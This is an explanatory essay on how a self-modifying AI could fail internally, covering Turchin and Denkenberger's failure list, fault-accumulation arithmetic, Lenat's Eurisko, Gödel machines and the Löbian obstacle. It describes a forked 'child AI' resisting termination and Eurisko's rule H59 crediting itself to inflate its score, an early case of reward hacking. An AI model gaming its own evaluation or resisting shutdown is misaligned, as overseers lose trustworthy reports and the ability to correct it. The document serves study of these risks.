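# Self-modification and internal degradation as risks to a single advanced AI system

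## How an advanced AI could fail from within

An advanced AI system could fail without an outside attack. If it can rewrite itself, a single bad change could disable it. It could also degrade internally as small faults pass from one version to the next and build up. Parts of the system could begin to pursue their own goals, much as cancer cells do in a body. Such failures matter most in a system that has no equal, since nothing else could correct it or take over its work. The literature on them is small, and most of it is about systems that nobody has built. Turchin and Denkenberger give the fullest list in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, and they remark that other researchers have generally ignored the chance that a mature AI halts.

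### Self-modification and the singleton

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), memory, goals or procedures. Building a replacement for itself also counts. The resulting version is called the successor. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "self-modification" more narrowly, for rewriting that leaves the underlying algorithm unchanged, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection. He uses "self-improvement" for changes that raise performance, and "recursive self-improvement" for changes that also raise the system's skill at making the next improvement, so that it gets "better at getting better".

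Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improvement to bring quickly diminishing returns. For example, a program that optimises other programs for speed might, when run on its own code, become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% more on the second, then gain nothing after a few more passes. These figures are only illustrative. He does not count this as recursive self-improvement, nor does he count buying more memory, though engineering a faster type of memory would qualify. In 2015 he knew of no working system that improved itself recursively.

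Over many rounds such a system would replace most of its own code, which makes it hard to say what the "self" is. Yampolskiy suggests that the system is really trying to create a different system that achieves the same goals better. He reports a formal definition by Mahoney in which each program in a sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … outputs the next one, and each improves on its predecessor with respect to a single goal function G. G is fixed by definition, but a real system would have to preserve its goals at every step and would need some way to check that it had.

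In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom allows for an enormous variety of independent agents within a singleton, each with its own goals.

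Taken literally, this definition rules out fatal internal failure, because it requires that a singleton be able to prevent internal threats. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, questions whether any agency could have that power, and introduces the idea of an inevitable threat, which eliminates an agency whatever the agency does. Bostrom is more guarded when he discusses stability than in his definition, writing that a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. Those technologies are meant for use against challengers and would do little about a corrupted line in the singleton's goal description or a bug in the surveillance software. It seems safer to treat protection from internal threats as something an AI singleton would have to achieve and then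 maintain.

Bostrom also explains that a lapse would be hard to correct because a singleton has no neighbours. In a world of many states, one that stagnates may fall behind its competitors or be invaded, its people may emigrate, and better technology may reach it from its neighbours.

### Stopping, changing goals and splitting

The simplest internal failure is that the system stops. It might crash while installing a change to its own code, or enter an infinite loop, which looks like a halt from outside. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a system might finish the task its designers gave it and have nothing left to do. People who depend on the system would notice any of these failures.

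A system's designers might not notice that its goals have changed if it keeps working as capably as before. A fault could suddenly alter the stored description of the goal. The change could also develop gradually over many versions without anyone having chosen it, which is called goal drift. Reward hacking has a similar effect, because the system raises its measured score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The system's own checks may give no warning in any of these cases, since it may be judging its conduct against the altered goals.

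A system could also split if a subagent, meaning a part or copy that can pursue its own objective, comes into conflict with the rest of the system. Each side may function well by its own standards. The split is hard to repair because there may be no part left with both the authority and the power to do so.

One failure can turn into another, as when a halt leads to a split. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a singleton whose centre halts while its robots keep running without supervision and evolve dangerous behaviour.

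### Turchin and Denkenberger's list

They start with complexity. The number of possible internal states of a system grows combinatorially with its parts, so testing becomes difficult and later intractable. The bugs they worry about come from interactions between parts of the system, not just slips in the code. They expect this to limit the growth of most self-improving AIs or push them onto paths that are more likely to fail. They think an AI with competitors would probably take the risky path.

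The lowest-level faults are in hardware. A highly centralised AI may have one critical computer, and the decay of a single atom could flip a bit in an important place, such as the description of the goal function, with cascading consequences. Bugs in the code are a higher-level fault. A self-improving AI may introduce new bugs in each version, and they become more likely the more often it rewrites itself. It may also have to reboot for a change to take effect, and it may lose control of its surroundings while it does. Eventually it could become so complex that it can no longer predict its own behaviour.

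Some faults would predate any self-modification. The first programmers may have left what Turchin and Denkenberger call "sleeping" bugs, which appear only very late in development. Such bugs would be a problem for any scheme that treats the original version as a safe fallback.

The two authors' remaining entries concern conflict between parts of the AI. Self-replicating units could arise inside it and disrupt it as viruses do. The authors cite Eurisko, a program that used its rules to rewrite those rules, as a precedent. Self-serving subagents could have the same effect, such as a fleet of robots on a space expedition too far from the centre for constant control. In an AI the size of a galaxy, messages would travel so slowly that an order to end a revolt might come too late. Subagents need not begin as separate machines, because conflicting subgoals may also develop into subagents that fight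 over resources. The authors liken this to conflict inside human minds and nation-states.

Copies can diverge as well. Programmers speak of a fork when a second version of a program appears with slightly different parameters. A self-improving AI would produce forks in the ordinary course of testing: a "father AI" builds a "child AI", tests it and decides to terminate it, and the child resists. The child would have approximately the same resources as its parent, so the parent could not count on winning. (The list ends with infection by a message from an alien AI, which is an external threat.)

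Turchin and Denkenberger describe "revolutionary self-improvement", in which an AI rewrites its source code, tests the result in some environment, stops the version now running and starts the new one. Every such upgrade therefore includes a halt, and the danger is that the restart goes wrong. They also expect the risk of reward hacking to accumulate with each round.

The two authors do not estimate how likely these failures are. They leave relative probabilities to future work, and their one general judgement is that late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event". They hope that a superhuman AI would devise ways to recover from most bugs, such as a safe mode. A less centralised design, modelled on the Internet, might resist bugs better but have more conflict between its parts. They overstate the danger when they use Alan Turing's halting problem to argue that nobody, including the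 AI, can predict whether or when it will halt. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs will halt, or that others never will.

### How small faults add up

Yampolskiy argues that a self-improving system can accumulate bugs over many generations. The system tests each candidate version and keeps the ones that perform well. These tests remove bugs that hurt performance but miss those that don't, so seemingly harmless bugs survive into the successor, which is the base for the next round. Over generations, these bugs can build on one another, as mutations do in a line of organisms. Once enough have accumulated, the system begins to malfunction, breaks down completely, or makes mistakes in evaluating its own future versions.

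The last of these outcomes is the most troubling, because evaluation keeps the other faults out. Once it weakens, worse versions pass, and they in turn evaluate their successors. Yampolskiy mentions several reasons to expect problems with evaluation. A new version may be better at chess and worse at poker, with no obvious way to tell whether it is better overall. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. And a system that could at first analyse itself completely may lose that ability as it grows more complex.

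Yampolskiy offers no model or data for the accumulation itself, and the comparison with mutation can also support the opposite conclusion. Living lineages have carried mutations for billions of years without collapsing, since selection removes many of the harmful ones and cells repair much of their DNA. Yampolskiy also raises the possibility that an AI could protect itself by keeping certain segments, such as the encoded goals and the verification module, unchanged from generation to generation, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share. He leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system could work that way. His argument does establish that passing every test is weak evidence of health if the tests measure only performance.

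Simple arithmetic shows how fast even a small risk grows with repetition. Suppose that each change has a probability p of introducing a fatal fault that nobody detects. A single change is then safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent changes are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one fatal fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the risk is about 63%. It passes one half at the 693rd change. For small p, the risk depends almost entirely on the product of p and n, so a system that makes ten times as many changes has to make each one ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

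| Fatal-fault chance per change (p) | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These values of p are only illustrative, and the formula rests on assumptions that may well be false, including that p is constant. With any constant p above zero, a fatal fault becomes certain in the long run. But a system that gets better at programming might also get better at avoiding mistakes. If p started at 0.001 and halved with every change, the total risk over an unlimited future would stay below 0.2%. Yampolskiy's argument suggests that p would instead rise as hidden faults pile up.

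The formula also treats the changes as independent. Real faults may cluster, for instance because one gap in the tests lets many related faults through. For the same average p, clustering lowers the chance of at least one fatal fault. In the extreme case, where either every change has a fatal fault or none does, that chance is just p.

Finally, the formula leaves out repair. A further check that caught 99% of the fatal faults would cut the 63% to about 1%. Real checks can be much weaker. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes a retrospective test of an automated code reviewer. Run on every change, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. Human engineers had already missed those bugs, so the figure is not a general detection rate, but a check that caught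 a third of the fatal faults would cut the 63% only to about 49%. Eurisko, recent self-editing coding agents, and the body's cells each test one or more of these assumptions.

### How far AI builds AI now

By Anthropic's account, no AI system yet builds its successor alone, though AI does a large and growing share of the work. In the June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and warned that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors. In September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, meaning that it completed most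 of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. All these figures are self-reported, and Claude helped produce the September ones. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude research how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a partial outside check. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers guessed that AI itself explained much of the gain, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, METR relied on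 data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

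## Eurisko, a program whose rules rewrote its rules

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and a war game, and could rewrite the rules that guided its search. In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described six years of work on it at Stanford University. Turchin and Denkenberger call it the first self-improving AI. Lenat reported the program's breakdowns as well as its successes, which makes it a good early test of Yampolskiy's worry about systems that evaluate their own changes.

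Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as studying the inverse of an interesting function. By altering and combining its concepts, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and the primes. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM began to grow less productive after about 200 discoveries. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM wasted effort on ideas like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic. AM could make new concepts but no new heuristics, so he built Eurisko to make both.

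### Concepts, scores and rules in one format

Eurisko stored each concept as a frame, a record with labelled slots, which Lenat called a unit. The unit for the energy gun, a spaceship weapon in the war game, had slots for the categories it belonged to, the damage it did and how many of them a ship could carry. It also had two scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. "Worth" measured how useful energy guns were to a ship, and "MyWorth" measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. Both started at 500. Worth dropped to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to the gun. MyWorth dropped to 400 because Eurisko had found little when it looked for analogies between the gun and other weapons.

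Another slot, MyCreator, held the name of the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had produced it. Such records let the program look for patterns in its own history, such as in how one new heuristic's attempts had turned out.

The heuristics were units too, with their own slots and scores, so a rule for altering concepts could also alter other rules without any special machinery. Lenat describes one case in detail. Eurisko had often used a rule named H12, and another rule recommended generalising anything with a long record of success. H12 was considered only when several conditions all held, so Eurisko made a variant that was considered when any one of them held. The variant's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than H12, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, one of which prohibited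 replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. It gave each new rule only some chance of taking effect, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two (one in altered form), which made a repeat of the mistake less likely.

Changes to the program's deeper workings went worse. Lenat had stored the control procedure, a loop that selects a task, does it and reviews the result, as units, so that Eurisko could modify it. He writes that this "has always resulted in bugs". He had also made units for about half of Eurisko's own functions and for 200 common functions of Lisp, the language he wrote it in. Eurisko discovered that EQ, a fast test of sameness in Lisp, is a stricter version of the slower EQUAL, and went through its own code replacing one with the other. A few replacements improved the code, but most swaps of EQUAL for EQ were "downright bugs". The same line of investigation led Eurisko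 to Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols of the language, and to an operation on them that could "destroy its environment". Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program had the means.

Lenat blames the form of the code. The parts of a large program depend on each other so closely that a random change usually breaks something. Eurisko succeeded in rewriting functions only where he had divided them into units, with a few lines of a known type and purpose in each slot. His early attempts to let heuristics rewrite one another had also failed repeatedly, because each rule consisted of two big blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, some over a page long. Over the years he spread this code across many kinds of slot, and as the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce useful rules.

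The earlier arithmetic of repeated changes assumed a constant chance p of a fatal fault. Lenat's bugs were mostly visible, so they provide no estimate of p. But they do suggest that the chance of a faulty change depends heavily on how designers lay out a system's parts, and can differ widely between parts of one system.

### The fleet tournament

Eurisko's best-known demonstration was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game with a national tournament in fleet design. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there were something like 10⁵⁰ possible ship designs. Lenat added 146 units for the game by hand and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to the design that the game's makers had found best using their own computer model.

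Eurisko altered the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. It then compared winners with losers and turned the differences into new design rules, which guided the next round of changes. This took 1,300 hours of computer time and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. It won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

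Lenat did much of the work himself. After about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". Over 1,300 hours, that comes to about a hundred inspections. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

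Lenat also admits that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rulebook and little about real naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. This suited Lenat, whose goal was to win the tournament. But a search that is good at finding loopholes in a rulebook may also find them in the scoring system that controls the search.

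### The rule that credited itself and the rule that deleted itself

Eurisko's search found such a gap. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but at first could not see what made the rule so good. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's version, the rule picked out the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name into their MyCreator slots, but in both accounts it did nothing useful.

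Eurisko scored its rules using a record of which rule had discovered what, and the rules could write to that record. Trial and error produced H59, a rule that raised its own score and was therefore rated among the best in the system. This shows that a self-modifying program can corrupt its own evaluation without outside interference or any intention to deceive. H59 is an early case of reward hacking, which also occurs in recent agents that edit their own code.

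Lenat found this kind of tampering particularly hard to stop because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might write into it. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Yampolskiy's idea of carrying an AI's encoded goals and verification module unchanged from version to version follows the same principle.

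Protected code stops rules from rewriting the scoring, but it doesn't help if the score already rewards the wrong thing. A rule can then exploit the score, just as the ships with 101 crew exploited the rulebook. A bug inside the protected layer stays there until a person fixes it, and the program can't improve that part of itself. Lenat gives no details of what his layer contained and no measure of how well it worked.

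Lenat describes a second fault as "even stranger". During a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem. He calls this lucky. If Eurisko had deleted its heuristics in a different order, it could have lost most of what it had learned before it deleted this one. Protecting the scoring code would not obviously have helped, since deleting poor rules was part of Eurisko's normal work.

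### Did a rule kill Eurisko?

Turchin and Denkenberger write that a self-replicating rule "killed" Eurisko, citing Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They mention the rule that tampered with the scoring in a separate passage, so they seem to mean a different rule here.

Lenat's 1983 paper contains no such event. H59 spread its name through the records rather than copying itself, and Lenat treats it as a problem he had dealt with. He closes the paper with plans to concentrate on three-dimensional circuit design, and he was looking forward to the 1983 tournament. Lenat and Brown don't mention a fatal rule in the abstract of their article either. They write that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than they expected and that they had "just now achieved some successes". An abstract of the January 1983 conference version, reproduced on the blog page *Doug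 Lenat* (2023), describes their current research as getting Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots.

The closest match is in Johnson's article, which reports that a "mutant" heuristic would sometimes do little more than trigger itself repeatedly, putting the program into an infinite loop. That resembles the self-copying parasites of evolving software, and it could ruin a night's run. But Johnson presents it as an ordinary bug in a program that was still in use in August 1984. He also says Eurisko stopped competing because the organisers told Lenat they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won again. On this evidence, "killed" is wrong unless it refers to single runs.

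### Why the discoveries ran short

The evidence that Eurisko's results were uneven is stronger than the evidence that the program stalled. In mathematics, Eurisko produced about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours of running. Two hundred of them proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests this was because mathematicians had already explored the area thoroughly and because he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

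His general explanation is representation, the format in which a program holds its knowledge. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produced another sensible idea. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes stopped producing useful results. Eurisko faced the same danger whenever its existing slots were no longer adequate for its concepts. Lenat expected it to start "thrashing", working hard for little result, unless it kept adding new kinds of slot. It added about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown likewise give representation the "crucial and unique role".

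Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to rebuild Lenat's programs under the name Cyrano and came to a somewhat different diagnosis. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepts that it matters how well the format fits the subject, but thinks this is only part of the explanation. A discovery program builds each round of concepts out of the previous round, so its methods must be able to work on their own output. In a later paper with the same main title, Haase (1987) argues that if they can't, progress halts at that level.

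His main example is the AM heuristic CANONIZE, which gave AM its concept of number. It replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that all lists of three items became the same list, which could stand for the number three. But AM used CANONIZE only once, because it could recognise only a few simple alterations to lists, and the numbers it had produced had no such structure for it to work on.

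Haase writes that Lenat's plan to keep the program productive with heuristics about heuristics would appear to have failed, though he calls a blanket condemnation unfair. Eurisko's development led to general-purpose heuristics much like the ones Haase built into Cyrano. He also argues that any such program must eventually examine and modify its own search methods, because their performance declines as its vocabulary grows. This conflicts somewhat with Lenat's remedy for H59, so a designer has to freeze enough of the program to keep the scoring reliable while leaving enough open to change that it can keep making discoveries.

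Both diagnoses concern a program that runs out of productive changes to make, which could happen even to an undamaged system. Yampolskiy's argument, by contrast, involves hidden faults that accumulate from version to version. The evidence for both diagnoses is thin, since most of it comes from AM and Haase had only partly rebuilt the two programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it failed.

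### Daily repair and missing source code

Because Lenat intervened so often, nobody knows what Eurisko would have become if left alone. He removed bad rules before they could do lasting damage or build on one another. His opinions also affected the scores, so even a sound rule's Worth partly reflected what he liked. Eurisko was small enough for one person to read a suspicious rule and work out what it did. Lenat found H59 this way, after Eurisko's own scoring had failed to flag it.

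Other researchers could not check any of this for about forty years. Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, published few technical details, and in later decades said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) recounts how a programmer found the files in November 2023 in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected them until Lenat's death that year. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived form of Lenat's Lisp system with almost no changes to the code. Researchers can now leave Eurisko running without daily repairs and see whether rules like H59 come back.

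## The Gödel machine and the limits of proving a change safe

Eurisko made a change first and scored it afterwards, so a rule that tampered with the records could be rated among its best. A more cautious system would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. This is attractive because small risks add up over repeated changes. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, keeping the total risk of fatal error below 1% requires a risk per rewrite below about one in a hundred billion, and no practical amount of testing can establish a figure that low.

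In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out such a design. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that approves rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. Schmidhuber contrasts the machine with Lenat's program and several of his own earlier programs, which measured whether changes had helped but did not necessarily favour changes that were provably good. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

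### How the machine approves a rewrite

The machine has a single life of T time steps, during which it receives inputs and rewards and produces outputs. Its goal is to maximise a utility function u. In the standard example, u is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state (including its code), Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value. A designer could choose a different function, such as the reward in the worst case.

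The initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what each operation costs, how the environment may respond, what the initial software contains, and what u is. It then works as follows:

1. It runs small programs that write proofs line by line. Shorter programs get more running time, and the time limits grow from round to round.
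2. These programs can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the observed contents of the machine's own memory. An invalid step therefore cannot enter a proof.
3. They can also write a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite.
4. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This is the statement that, at a given time t₁, running *switchprog* has higher utility than keeping the present software:

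   u(switch at t₁) > u(keep the present software at t₁)

5. If it is, and if t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog*. This program can overwrite all the software, proof searcher included.

### The optimality theorem and its conditions

If the machine keeps its present software, that software will go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof of the target theorem has to take later rewrites into account. Schmidhuber derives his global optimality theorem from this requirement. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, so the machine never accepts a small improvement when waiting would be better.

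He gives the same answer to readers who ask what stops a later change from being destructive. A rewrite must be provably useful given all the future self-changes it prepares the way for. If the conditions hold, this deals with Yampolskiy's worry about harmless-looking bugs that build on one another, because the proof covers a bug's later effects as well as its immediate ones.

A proof that a rewrite is useful can be trusted only if the machine's axioms are consistent and true. A machine with inconsistent axioms could prove any rewrite useful, because every statement follows from inconsistent axioms. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, one axiom might be that a memory cell changes only when an instruction changes it. Stray radiation can also flip a bit, so a rewrite proved useful from this axiom may fail on the real machine. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware is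 prone to error and suggests that a realistic version should reason about its hardware in probabilities. Its proofs would then establish only that a rewrite is probably good, leaving a small risk with each rewrite.

The guarantee is also relative to the utility function. The machine can replace this function only if it can prove the replacement is better by the old function's standard. This rules out careless changes of goal but doesn't correct a function that was wrong from the start. In one case Schmidhuber gives, the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. An observer could easily take this for a breakdown, but the rewrite is optimal according to the theorem.

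Finally, the machine has to be able to find the proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent theory that covers arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs cannot prove some true statements. A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, or cannot prove with the time and memory it has, and environments can be constructed in which it never proves a target theorem. It would then run its original problem solver for its whole lifetime, safe from bad rewrites but never improving on its original design. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this because, he argues, humans can't do much either where no proof exists. This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers regularly make useful changes based on tests and partial evidence.

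### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A more specific problem arises when the successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle and analysed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, with help from workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They sought "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

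Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved the action safe in some theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same policy but finds proofs faster. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, and if it could, it would have little reason to build the successor. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe in T before taking it. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, the agent must prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.

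A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explain it in words: a theory that can establish "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. With □P for "T proves P", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

The standard proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P" (□L → P).

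1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, which is what L amounts to. It can also verify that it has proved L, so it proves P. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, which therefore proves □L → □P.
3. Together with the supposition, this yields a proof in T of □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can verify that too, so it proves □L, and from □L → P it proves P.

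So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can prove P anyway. If the agent could prove in T that every action with a safety proof in T is safe, Löb's theorem would apply to each action, and T would prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent with a reliable theory therefore cannot have this general assurance about a successor that uses the same theory, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

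This problem also affects the Gödel machine, because its optimality theorem covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. When the value of a rewrite depends on the successor's proofs being right, the machine may be unable to find the proof it needs.

Requiring every successor to attach a safety proof to each of its actions does not help, because the obstacle arises in exactly that arrangement. Limits on memory and speed do not remove it either, since logicians have proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. Human designers who are confident that T is reliable are in a better position, because they can install a fixed proof checker that must approve every action, without requiring the system to justify the checker. The system cannot improve this checker, just as Eurisko could not improve Lenat's protected layer.

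### A chain of weaker theories

The agent can prove a theory reliable if its own theory is stronger. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory of arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₃ can then approve a short line of successors:

| Version | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve on this basis |
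|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | one that uses T₂ |
| After 1 rewrite | T₂ | one that uses T₁ |
| After 2 rewrites | T₁ | one that uses T₀ |
| After 3 rewrites | T₀ | none |

The last version can still act on its own proofs in T₀, but it can't approve a successor that does the same. It therefore has to either keep its current code or make the next change without a general proof of safety.

Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this, since an agent with T₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand rewrites. A theory that contained all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on would let the first successor use any Tₙ, however large n is, but only n further rewrites would remain after that. It is also odd that each version should be more capable than the one before it, yet has to reason from weaker axioms. The loss matters for approving successors, though it may hardly matter for everyday engineering, since T₀ already covers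 a great deal of mathematics.

The obstacle is a proven limit on systems that act only on formal proof, and it does not show that a self-modifying AI would decay. Such a system would stop improving when it reached the limit. The danger comes if it then drops the requirement for proof and keeps changing itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent that assumes without grounds that its successors are reliable can fail in a different way. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that it doesn't need to press the button because its future self will, so the button never gets pressed. Logicians call this the procrastination paradox. Yampolskiy applies it to self-improvement, where a system might put off a change indefinitely if the change would be just as good tomorrow.

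Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. They want an agent to have good grounds for relying on a later version of itself without being able to predict exactly what that version will do, much as a driver can plan a route through a new city without planning each step. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The results they knew of in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which stop at an outcome that is good enough.

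Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, MIRI researchers studying probabilistic reflection showed that it is possible to assign consistent probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities, and to be right about those probabilities to within any margin, however small. Requiring exact values would bring back paradoxes like "this sentence is false." The result removes a logical barrier to self-knowledge, but the researchers proved only that such an assignment exists and gave no way to compute it.

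Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for revising those probabilities over time. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, set so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. A reasoner that uses this procedure gradually becomes confident that its theory is consistent and that its own later estimates are reliable. These guarantees about its beliefs hold in the long run, with no useful limit on the mistakes made before then, and they do not establish which self-modifications an agent should make.

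Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up that question for agents that maximise expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though Armstrong had not shown that such agents tile. They use agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have committed to before it knew its situation. They also assume a fair world, in which rewards depend on an agent's outward behaviour and not on how it makes decisions.

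In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response for every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world both have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result "not very satisfying", because a single calculation determines every response and no version of the agent ever has to rely on another. A second theorem covers agents that choose one response at a time. It assumes that the separate choices fit together well, and Demski and colleagues object that this comes close to assuming that the agent already thinks its own decisions are good. They present both results as sketches.

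The theorems show only that an agent has no positive reason to change itself, and it could still be indifferent to doing so. The model also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work as intended and that the hardware runs the software faithfully, so it does not cover a botched update or a corrupted memory cell.

### The Munchausen obstacle

More broadly, Yampolskiy questions whether a system can understand itself well enough to improve itself at all. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, the simplest system able to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. The intelligence needed for self-understanding may also increase exponentially as a system grows, so he thinks a system could lose its understanding of itself.

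He supports this by arguing that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving nowhere to record the result. Any extra memory becomes part of the system, so the system has to model that too, which leads to an infinite regress of self-models.

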